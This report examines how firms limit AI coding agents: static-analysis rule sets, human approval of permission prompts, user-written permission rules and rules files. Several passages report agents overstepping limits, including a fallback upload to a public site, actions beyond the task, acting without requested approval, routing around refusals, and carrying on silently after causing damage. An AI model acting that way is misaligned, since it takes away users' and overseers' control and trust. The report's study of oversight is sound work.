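One of Google's checks, for example, flagged code that passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function. About once a week, a developer complained that the check was wrong. The check was right every time, because the function, unlike similar ones, accepted only one kind of placeholder. The team rewrote the check's message to explain this, and the complaints stopped.

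Google sets a stricter standard for checks that stop code from compiling. They must have no effective false positives, concern correctness rather than style, and flag only faults that are easy to fix. Before switching on a check, the team that maintains it repairs every existing case of the fault in the company's code. Of the developers who received such repairs, 57% were happy to have them, 41% were neutral and 2% were annoyed. The standard resembles the lesson from hospital hard stops, that a block suits only actions that are almost never right.

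The limit on effective false positives is 10% for checks that only comment during code review. Sadowski admits choosing this figure "somewhat arbitrarily", though other companies use a similar limit.

To keep the checks within that limit, Google put buttons beside each comment. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, in *Tricorder* (2015), a paper about the system that displays the comments, give the formula:

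not-useful rate = "not useful" clicks / ("not useful" + "please fix" + "apply fix" clicks).

Tricorder, Google's static analysis platform, tracks how often developers mark each check's results "not useful". When that rate reaches 10%, the check goes on probation and its author has to show progress. Above 25%, Google may switch the check off immediately. In practice, the Tricorder team usually helps the author improve the check, and it has rarely had to remove one permanently.

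The formula does not count developers who ignore a comment without clicking anything. In 2015 Tricorder produced an average of 93,000 findings a day, of which 716 received a "please fix" click and 48 a "not useful" click. Most findings concerned lines the developer had not changed, so the review tool hid them by default. Some developers also fixed faults without using the buttons. But Google could not measure how many findings developers saw. A low not-useful rate shows that few developers were annoyed enough to complain, but it does not show that they acted on 90% of the warnings.

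Whether developers accept a check depends on how easily they can fix what it finds, as well as on its accuracy. In *Long-term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives*, researchers at Amazon say that when developers often ignore a rule's recommendations, the rule is producing either many false alarms or advice they cannot act on. One participant in *The current state of security* (2024), another set of interviews in the German software industry, described security requirements from the company's own data centre that were sometimes impossible to meet in the cloud: "Then you have a finding, but you also have no solution."

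Google lets the author of a check attach a ready-made fix, and by 2018 developers were applying about 3,000 of these fixes a day. The software firm could do the equivalent by showing a message whenever the network limit blocks a package source, with the name of an approved source and a link for requesting an exception.

### Google's large rule set

Google's checks are strong evidence for comprehensive rule sets. Tricorder had about 30 analysers in 2015 and 146 by January 2018, some containing dozens of checks. Other teams wrote 125 of the 146. Developers had also contributed 733 checks to Error Prone, a tool for Java code that produces both compiler errors and review comments.

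| | 2015 | January 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysers | About 30 | 146 |
| "Please fix" clicks a day | 716 | Over 5,000 |
| "Not useful" clicks a day | 48 | 250 |
| Complaints as a share of these clicks | 6.3% | Under 5% |

The share of complaints about Tricorder's checks did not rise as the set grew almost fivefold, partly because check writers had to repair or withdraw checks that annoyed people. A firm with as many checks but no such rule could expect a worse result. The central work need not take many people. In 2015 two or three people maintained Tricorder, and check writers maintained their own checks.

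Google gives its developers less freedom than the comprehensive model usually allows, because projects can choose their settings but individual developers cannot. When developers had personal settings, one would clean up a type of fault while colleagues who had hidden the warning kept adding more, and the first developer would eventually abandon the tool. Personal settings also concealed mistakes in the checks. One tool was applying C++ rules to files written in Objective-C, and the affected developers had hidden all its results. Google learned of the mistake only after it removed the option to hide results.

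Projects need some choice over which checks they run. For example, one optional check warns about changes that would make stored data incompatible with newer software. It helps teams that store data in that format but annoys other teams. By 2018 Google had about 70 optional analysers, and 2,500 projects used at least one. Some teams asked for their own checks to block changes, usually narrow checks with no false positives.

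Facebook also reduces the burden by sending different warnings to different people. Its Zoncolan tool, which looks for security and privacy faults, lets security engineers see every alarm but runs only about a third of its categories on developers' new changes. It sends comments directly to the developer only in the most reliable categories, and an on-call engineer checks the rest first. Distefano and colleagues report that people acted on about 80% of Zoncolan's findings and that it detected 43.3% of severe security bugs. The software firm could keep many of its 150 rules but send most of the warnings to its security team, if that team has time to read them.

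### How projects configure rule libraries

Linters are static analysis tools that check code for style and good practice as well as errors. Each project chooses its rules from a library, much as teams would under the comprehensive approach. *Understanding Python Linters through a Comprehensive and Systematic Empirical Study* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five Python linters with 1,551 rules between them. About 72% of the rules concern style or best practice, on which competent teams can differ, and the other 28% concern code that is wrong in some way.

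Yang and colleagues also examined 3,094 projects that use these linters. For most of the linters, projects agreed on which rules to disable, mainly style rules, but varied in which ones they enabled. A central team could improve its defaults by removing the rules that nearly everyone turns off and letting teams add those that suit their work.

More than half of the projects used several linters, so many developers evidently want more rules than one tool provides, although the sample leaves out projects that rejected linters altogether. A longer list of rules doesn't have to slow people down. Ruff had the most rules, 863, and typically finished within a second, while Pylint, with 469, could take more than 1,000 seconds on a project with every rule switched on.

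The five linters have 443 options that control where and how the rules apply, so configuring them takes more effort than the length of the list suggests. *Still Manual?* (2026) examined 90 questions from the help site Stack Overflow about using linters to apply coding standards. In 50 of them, the user was struggling to find the right setting or set it correctly. Like the questions about hardening, these show what goes wrong but not how often.

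*The Adoption of JavaScript Linters in Practice* (Tómasdóttir, Aniche and van Deursen, 2020) studied ESLint, the most popular linter for JavaScript. *Adoption of JavaScript Linters* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2022), a commentary on the study, reports that creating and maintaining configurations ranked high among developers' difficulties. This surprised the commentator a little, because their own team uses the default settings and has no configuration to maintain.

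### How much does the number of rules matter?

None of these studies varied only the number of rules, so they cannot isolate its effect. At Facebook, timing and relevance clearly mattered more than the number of rules, because the fix rate changed greatly while the analysis stayed the same. Google's growing rule set suggests that developers may accept many checks if the checks are accurate and the problems they flag are easy to fix, at least when somebody keeps removing bad checks.

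The number of warnings matters more when they pile up. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) says that an engineer can easily have hundreds of tasks waiting, and that an important signal can get lost among less important ones. More accurate checks would shorten the queue, but several hundred real faults would still be too many for one person. The firm should therefore be more cautious about adding rules that create tasks for later than about rules whose warnings developers can deal with immediately.

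Developers' acceptance is also a poor guide to which security limits to keep. Google can switch off an unpopular style check at little risk, but the firm cannot safely drop its limit on passwords and keys because one stop in ten annoys somebody. Distefano and colleagues accept more false alarms for security and privacy faults than for other kinds, because missing one does more harm. If developers keep complaining about an essential limit, the firm should make exceptions faster or offer a safe way to do the same work.

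## How well do people review an agent's actions?

A permission prompt protects a firm only if the person answering it can tell a harmful action from a harmless one. A developer who accepts the prompts without complaint may be unable to judge them, or may have stopped reading them. In several studies from 2026, researchers measured how often people catch a dangerous request and asked developers what they look at.

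### What a prompt asks people to judge

A Claude Code prompt like Anthropic's `npm test` example shows a short description and the exact command. To answer it well, developers also have to work out for themselves what the command will do on this particular computer, whether the task requires it, and whether they could undo the result.

A command's effect can be hard to tell from its text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a dense script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. The script's only effect was to change "hello" to "replaced" in a file one level above the working folder. The prompt also included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can edit many other files too.

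A short command can do more than the approval prompt shows. A user who approves `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever that script contains. An ordinary build command can run code from a malicious package, which might read the user's login keys.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that measured how often people catch a bad request. It paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

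The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, which has a second model check each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. These figures imply that both stopped 137 of the commands and neither stopped 110.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
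|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The software developer Simon Willison points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so using both auto mode and human review would have stopped 89.6% of the commands instead of 89%.

People also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Alert fatigue could explain the decline, but the late swaps may also have reached less careful people, because testers who click quickly may see more prompts and Anthropic does not say whether the vendor timed the swaps at random.

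Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts that day, so tiredness within a session explains only a small part of the failure. Habits from earlier work may explain more, since professional testers could have clicked through thousands of prompts before the study began.

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers worked in an unfamiliar environment on code that was not theirs, and had little to lose if a command destroyed it, so some may have approved deletions they would have refused on their own computers. The 13.6% is therefore probably too low for engineers protecting their own systems, though nobody knows by how much. The experiment also gives no false-block rate for auto mode, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored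 100%.

### Approvals in everyday work

Anthropic also studied sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

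This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, the share with serious harm would be lower in that mode even if both modes were equally safe.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, most of which are probably harmless. So the same users are willing to say no when they have an opinion about what they are reading.

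A developer can reject a plan because it is overcomplicated or uses the wrong library, so the higher rate does not show that people spot dangers in plans. Developers also reported stepping in for reasons other than danger in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. About 65% said they step in when an agent misunderstands the task or heads in the wrong direction, compared with 34% when it is about to run a risky command.

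Approving a plan also does not determine what the agent will do when the plan fails. In the incident at Anthropic, a reviewer who had approved Claude's upload to an internal drive would probably never have seen its fallback to a public site. Reviewing a plan is a good way to check whether the agent has understood the task, but a firm still needs something that checks the agent's later actions.

### What developers say they check

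In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners about their permission decisions and then surveyed 115 others. Of those, 107 answered the questions on permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| How respondents handle permission requests | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
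| Look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges | 76.6% |
| Look harder at unexpected requests | 63.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

Most respondents seem to pay more attention to some types of action than others. While 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 82.2% were more willing to grant access when the agent worked in a controlled environment, 61.7% would never grant access to sensitive data and 56.1% would never grant administrator rights. Interviewees also considered whether a request fitted the task and whether they could reverse the result.

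These are sensible shortcuts for someone who cannot investigate every command, but they depend on the prompt showing what kind of action the agent is taking. A build command that secretly reads login keys looks neither unexpected nor sensitive. Read-only access is also less safe than it sounds, because a user cannot undo a password leak the way they can restore a deleted file from a backup.

Interviewees said they read less because familiar requests no longer seemed worth the effort and deadlines were tight, and some relied on a sandbox to limit the damage. One said that careful review defeated the purpose of a faster tool because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another described refusing several requests, after which the agent continued in a different way and the interviewee could not tell whether it was respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should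 let people distinguish between refusing one command and ruling out a whole approach.

The survey probably overstates how carefully people read permission requests, because it relies on volunteers' reports of their own behavior. While 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. Even people who read carefully may make a bad decision if the command is hard to interpret.

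Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action and found that 64% of developers often approve at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Often approving at least one type without close review was only slightly less common among developers who carefully review most or all of the agent's code (61%) than among the others (67%), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

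Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of these developers, 70% often did so for some type of action, compared with 43% of those who had not heard of one. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. This gives companies little reason to expect a warning email to make developers much more careful, though it does not show that awareness makes people careless.

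The same survey gives a reason for limits that apply to everyone. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much independence they gave their agents, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained 2.1%. The remaining 70% reflects other factors and measurement error. If this holds at the software firm, how well a prompt protects the production database depends heavily on which developer is using the agent.

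### When files were lost

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. The reports include 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses without demonstrated harm.

The researchers traced each report to the model, the harness, the user's review, or some combination. User review contributed to 105 reports, or 36%, compared with 168 for the model and 218 for the harness. In 80 of the 105, the user had let actions run without approval. In 31, the approval prompt lacked the information needed for a good decision, so at least six reports involved both problems.

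So the most common failure was that users didn't review the agent's actions at all. Clearer prompts would have helped those users only if the prompts had also been rare enough for them to leave on. Zhong and colleagues say that people turn prompts off because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session.

Public reports leave out the cases where someone read a prompt and refused, so they cannot show how much harm prompts prevent. They probably also over-represent dramatic losses. They do show that a mistaken approval can cause lasting damage. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the incidents and attacks caused damage that the user could not fully reverse. In 68% of the incidents and attacks where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, so users cannot count on it to tell them.

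### A model of a reviewer who tires

If attention runs out, asking about more actions could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simple model of this trade-off. A language model gives each action a risk score, actions above a threshold go to a human reviewer, and the rest run automatically. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

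where *ℓ* is the number of requests so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request, 90% of dangerous actions at the 30th, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

A dangerous action can get through if the threshold for review is so high that the action runs without review, or so low that the reviewer has already used up their attention on other requests. Turan tried different thresholds on 125 example actions and found the share of actions to send to the reviewer that let the fewest dangerous ones through.

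| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at the best share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Each request past the reviewer's capacity lowers their reliability on every later request by two percentage points, until it reaches the floor. Suppose three dangerous actions are still to come. One more request now reduces the expected number the reviewer will catch by 0.06 (3 × 0.02). If the reviewer is currently 80% reliable, the request is worth making only if the action has more than a 7.5% chance of being dangerous (0.06 / 0.8). Few of a coding agent's routine commands would be nearly that likely to be dangerous.

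Turan says the result follows directly from assuming that the reviewer tires, and is "not an empirical finding about real people". Nobody fitted the formula to data, and a different slope or floor would change the best share.

The 64% to 72% range is also probably far higher than the share of actions for which a real firm should ask for approval. Turan chose mostly difficult actions and labelled 83 of the 125 as needing approval or a block, whereas perhaps one in 1,000 of the software firm's actions is harmful. Turan's labels are debatable too. When three language models played a cautious, a pragmatic and a rule-bound reviewer, the pragmatic one called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45.

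The model is most optimistic about the fresh reviewer, who never makes a mistake. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the start.

### Would fewer prompts be enough?

We can use Anthropic's figures to estimate roughly how much the software firm could gain if its agent asked about fewer actions. Suppose the reviewer catches 17% of the harmful actions they see when there are few requests and 5% when there are many. If the agent asks about all 500 of its daily actions, the reviewer stops about 5% of the harmful ones. If it asks only about 20 actions a day chosen by a filter, and these include 60% of the harmful ones, the reviewer stops 17% of that 60%, or about 10% of all harmful actions.

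In this example, asking less often doubles the share of harmful actions the reviewer stops, but nine in ten still run. If the filter picked out less than 29% of the harmful actions (5/17), asking about everything would stop more of them. A prompt that raised the reviewer's catch rate from 17% to 50% would help more, because the same 20 requests would then stop 30% of the harmful actions.

Another experiment suggests that people do not necessarily answer prompts more carefully when they see fewer of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who had written their own rules in advance saw fewer prompts about overreach than people using other designs, but approved more of the actions.

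There are therefore good reasons to ask less often, though doing so won't help people understand a command they can't read. Fewer prompts save time and may keep people from turning prompts off altogether, which the file-damage reports suggest is a common cause of harm.

### Could a better prompt help?

One way to improve approval requests is to show users what an action did in a trial run. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts or discards them. It shows which files changed and asks beforehand only about sensitive access, such as reading a login key, which can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. On 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 and left it for the user to find in the other 3.

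Users may not find the damage. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026). When the fault was hidden and the supplied tests passed, participants fixed it in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required tests, but in only 35 did their checks produce evidence that could reveal the fault. Many reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults just after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The latter group had only six people, so the difference is a hint at most. The study concerns finished code, not permission prompts, but someone reviewing a batch of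 file changes has a similar job and could fail in the same way.

Giving people evidence they can inspect may help them review an agent's actions. Wu and colleagues found that developers who look at diffs, which show code changes line by line, were less likely to approve four risky types of action without close review, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. But careful people may be more likely both to look at diffs and to review risky actions closely, and Wu and colleagues present the idea that previews improve decisions as a hypothesis for others to test.

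In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers made 960 approval decisions using four kinds of prompt. Two kinds contained identical facts, but one listed earlier actions by time and the other linked them to their combined consequences, so comparing them isolates the effect of better organisation from that of extra information. Each volunteer made only 12 decisions, too few to show whether any advantage would last to the fiftieth prompt.

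People can also supervise an agent by watching it and stopping it if necessary, without approving each step. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied this with agents operating websites, including some sites with manipulative designs such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the tricks when they supervised the agent, often because they stopped it as soon as it did something unexpected. However, supervising increased their mental load, and they noticed less of the page outside the agent's path. A firm could hardly ask its developers to watch 500 actions a day this way, but it might ask them to watch a rare and risky job such as a database migration.

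Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list further ways to support reviewers, including reviewing related actions in one batch, letting software check whatever needs no judgement, and enforcing breaks. They argue that better tools won't solve the problem because no interface fully cures fatigue from long sessions. Their position paper draws largely on older research into automation, so it offers ideas to try more than proof that they work with agents.

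The software firm could follow one of their suggestions by planting known errors and counting how many its reviewers catch, much as Anthropic's vendor did when it changed the text of a prompt. If reviewers refused 14 of 100 planted requests, the true refusal rate would probably lie between about 7% and 21%, which is precise enough to show whether the prompts protect anything. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results to judge staff. The firm could reduce that risk by recording results by type of prompt rather than by person.

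## Do people write good standing rules for their own agents?

A standing rule covers a type of action in advance, so people don't have to judge each case while they work. Agent software usually offers three settings. "Allow" runs the action without a prompt, "never" blocks it, and "ask" prompts for permission every time. The comprehensive approach depends on teams choosing these settings well, because many of the software firm's 150 rules do nothing until a team turns them on.

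### An experiment with user-written rules

In August 2026, for *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, errands and travel. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for its tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions to help with budgeting.

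Everyone saw the same plain description of each action, but they used three different designs:

- 34 people approved or refused every action.
- 44 people had help from a model that screened the actions first. It let eight necessary actions run and passed the other ten, including all the overreach, to the person.
- 35 people began by choosing allow, ask or never for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

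| | Approve every action | Model screens first | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on prompts and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The rules cut the number of prompts by about 40%, but the assistant carried out 4.2 of the 7 overreach actions per person, compared with 2.8 when people approved everything. The assistant completed nearly all the necessary work under every design, so the other two groups did not do better just by refusing more of everything. The rules may not have saved time either, because the 13-second difference from approving every action could easily be due to chance. They would probably save time over months of use, since people write the rules once but have to answer prompts repeatedly.

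### Most rules put off the decision

The participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. As a result, 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions produced an approval prompt. People approved 133 of these, and another 15 ran under "allow" rules, so 148 overreach actions ran in total.

These approvals account for the whole gap between writing rules and reviewing every action. If the rules group had approved overreach at the same 40.3% rate as the people who reviewed every action, it would have blocked about 61% of it. Little of the difference in approval rates can have arisen because "never" rules had already removed the actions people would have refused. Even if we count every "never" as a refusal and every "allow" as an approval, the rules group said yes to 60.4% of overreach.

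The experiment cannot show why people approved more after writing rules. They may have felt that the rules already protected them, since they reported about as much control as the other groups.

"Ask" was often a reasonable choice. A "never" rule on spending would have blocked the lounge pass but also the ride to the airport, and "never" in all four categories would have blocked 6 of the 11 necessary actions. Every action involving private information was overreach, so "never" would not have blocked anything necessary in that category. Even so, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" for it. They had to set a general rule without knowing what would happen that day.

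Some people also approved things they had earlier said they would never want. Before the simulated day, participants answered questions about two examples in each category. In 56 cases, a participant answered "never" about an overreach action and later got a prompt for it because of an "ask" rule. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases. They may have reconsidered once they saw the details, or just gone along with the assistant.

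### What the experiment leaves open

The session took about 11 minutes and involved no real money or data. People might be more careful with their own bank accounts, or less careful after a month of prompts.

Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more people for the rules group alone. The result was similar among the 94 people originally assigned at random, with the rules blocking 25 percentage points less overreach than approving every action, but only 16 of those people wrote rules. In the full sample, after adjustment for the actions and their order, the rules blocked 20.1 points less than approving every action and 14.5 points less than screening. The difference from screening was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so the evidence is firm only for the comparison with approving every action.

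Not everyone would call all seven actions overreach. One was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and all 31 people in the rules group who were prompted about it approved it. Excluding that call makes the rules look worse, because the rules group then approved 61% of the overreach it saw in prompts, compared with 32% among people who were asked to approve every action.

A real product would also have to categorize each action. Yan assigned the categories by hand for the experiment, but separately tested a model that categorizes tools based on their descriptions. With a "never" rule in place, it failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4% that it should have let through.

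The experiment's biggest limitation for choosing between six limits and 150 rules is that participants had only four categories. It therefore tests what happens when users write the rules, but provides little evidence about a long library of rules. Narrower rules, such as one that allows messages only to people the user has written to before, might have made it easier for participants to decide in advance, or they might have left those on "ask" too.

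### How developers configure coding agents

Developers understand their tools better than Yan's participants did, but many of their rules are so broad that they limit very little. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt. It adds that 5% allow every command, and another 43% allow any program in a general-purpose language such as Python. Allowing any program in such a language is nearly as broad as allowing every command, because the agent can write a program to do almost anything.

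Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules, so between a quarter and a half of users have rules that allow almost anything. 62% of users have at some point turned off prompts or told the software to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off.

Yan's participants mostly chose "ask", while many developers have moved to a very broad "allow". The number of prompts may explain the difference, since people can put up with 18 but not hundreds. A broad rule can be sensible if a sandbox limits what the agent can reach, but Anthropic's figures don't show how many of these users have one. Broad access also makes it easier for an agent to overreach. One developer told Salerno and colleagues about giving an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others too.

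Developers also write limits into rules files, and it is hard to tell which of these the software could enforce. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, examined 481 public rules files for Claude Code and used a model to identify 870 security rules. Only about 4% to 16% had a matching built-in control, depending on how exact the match had to be. The harness can enforce "Never run npm publish", which forbids releasing a software package, by blocking that command. It has no built-in control for "Never put customer secrets in logs", because enforcing that rule requires judging what counts as a secret.

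Both rules are ordinary sentences in the same file, and the developer gets no feedback on whether anything will enforce them. Yan checked whether a control existed but not whether the developer had switched it on, so the share of rules in force is probably lower. A team can, however, enforce some of the remaining rules by writing extra code.

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) also suggests that explicit permissions are rare. Only 0.5% of 6,145 public agent configuration files declared any, compared with 33% of 24,436 files for automated workflows on GitHub. The agent figure is only indicative, partly because developers can keep permissions in private settings. About 74% of the agent files had at most one recorded revision, though many were only a few months old.

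Developers want better controls. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 56.1% asked for finer-grained permissions, and 50.5% said they set limits before the agent starts. In addition, 22.4% refuse blanket permission and prefer to answer each permission request.

### What the software lets users choose

People write poor rules partly because of the software. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set their own permissions and tried out five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI.

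Twelve of the 21 proposals try to reduce the work of writing rules. Six accept rules written in plain language, five predict the rules from the task and its context, and one predicts them from a small set of past decisions. Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, which matters because a rule that suits one task may allow too much in a later one.

The commercial agents were better at letting users change their minds, but they mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and review by a model that users could barely adjust. Michael and Roesner found no way to approve an action in advance in ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, and no way to set permissions at all in its agent mode, which controls a remote browser.

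Even an "ask" setting did not always work. Michael and Roesner set Anthropic's Claude chatbot to require approval before creating an email draft, and it created one without asking. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. A draft does little harm, but the user had no way of knowing that a model was making some of the decisions. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, old sessions still had access to a folder when the researchers reopened them, and the app offered no way to withdraw it. These products change quickly, so Anthropic may have fixed both problems.

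### Better starting rules, or different authors

Good default rules would help people who don't know what to choose. Yan's interface had nothing selected in advance. If it had set private information to "never" and the 23 people who chose "ask" had left it there, the group would have blocked 32 more overreach actions, raising the share blocked from 39.6% to 52.7% without stopping any necessary work. That would have closed about two thirds of the gap between standing rules and approving every action.

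That estimate depends on people keeping the default, and on a simulated day in which the assistant never needed private information. Microsoft's customers mostly kept their security defaults, and projects that use linters largely agree on which default rules to turn off. A central team can therefore often find settings that suit most people, but it should expect exceptions. For example, Michael and Roesner describe a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines, which doesn't work for a user who books through a specialist travel company.

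Administrators could also write the rules. They can study a month of the agent's actions before deciding, whereas Yan's participants had to guess, and one careful decision then serves everyone. Anthropic describes a customer, Garner Health, that made auto mode the default for all 550 employees and no longer depends on lists of permitted commands that staff compile by hand. While running, auto mode also ignores users' broadest "allow" rules, so the vendor in effect corrects what users wrote.

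No experiment appears to have compared administrators' rules with users' own. Administrators know less about each team's work, and a mistake in their rules affects everybody. The software firm's security team could set each rule in the library to "allow" or "never" where the answer is clear, and leave the rest to the teams.

### Rules proposed from past decisions

Software can also suggest a rule when someone makes a decision. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system that lets users choose between narrow and broad permissions that last. When an agent wants to search a sales folder, for instance, the user can allow searches of that folder only. If the agent later tries to search the user's home folder, ConLeash prompts the user again.

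In a study of 16 people, Li and colleagues compared ConLeash with the usual choice of allow, deny or always allow. Participants granted lasting permissions in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the usual choices, which suggests that people will decide more in advance if they can grant narrow permissions. Beforehand, 13 of the 16 had said they use "always allow" simply to get rid of prompts, so the usual wide permission is often weak evidence of what people want.

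Participants also wrote 48 limits in plain language, and ConLeash correctly enforced 45. It failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos".

The study is small, and it shows that people will grant narrow permissions, but not that they will refuse when the agent asks for more. ConLeash could also still produce many prompts. When Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions, 291 of the 1,435 tool calls (20%) went beyond what the user had permitted. At that rate, the software firm's agent would prompt its developers about 100 times a day.

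Other systems try to predict what the user would choose. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share for various tasks. Their model predicted the answers with 85.1% accuracy, or 66.9% without data on the person's earlier decisions. But a model that predicted these choices perfectly would also reproduce the participants' mistakes. None of them gave appropriate permissions throughout, and they shared too much far more often than too little.

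Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe Hedwig, a coding agent that asks for approval less often in parts of a project where the developer has already approved similar changes. They tested it on made-up histories of a cautious and a permissive developer. For the cautious one, Hedwig asked about all four changes that a judging model marked as needing approval, while Claude Code with the same preferences in its rules file asked about two. For the permissive one, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none. The test didn't include inconsistent preferences, which are the main difficulty in learning from real developers.

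Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or deadlines and shouldn't count as a preference. For example, software might propose an "allow" rule after five approvals in a row. Someone who approves 86.4% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's paid testers did, would approve five independent ones in a row about 48% of the time (0.864⁵). Five approvals are therefore weak evidence that an action is safe, or even that anyone read the prompts.

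A proposed rule is safer if a person can see what it will do before accepting it. Hedwig shows its interpretation of each written rule for the developer to confirm. *AC4A* (2026) turns a request, such as one for access to July's calendar, into a formal permission that the user can edit. Yan suggests going further and showing people which actions an "ask" rule would refer back to them.

The software firm could do this by running each proposed rule against the 10,000 actions in its records from the last month. If "ask" for installing packages would have produced 400 prompts, the team can expect about 20 interruptions per working day under that rule. It could then allow packages from the approved source, block other packages, and keep "ask" for the few cases that somebody will read.

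## Can an agent follow a long written rulebook?

Many of the software firm's 150 rules would only be advisory text in a rules file. Given enough rules, even a reliable model will break one. An agent that follows each rule 99% of the time, independently of the others, follows all of 10 rules 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰) and all of 160 rules 20% of the time (0.99¹⁶⁰). To follow all 150 of the firm's rules 90% of the time, it would have to follow each one 99.93% of the time.

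Agents break written rules for specific reasons as well as through the random slips this calculation assumes. There may be too many rules to satisfy at once, two rules may conflict, or the agent may read a rule and then not apply it. A shorter list helps with the first problem and perhaps the second, but not the third.

### Too many rules at once

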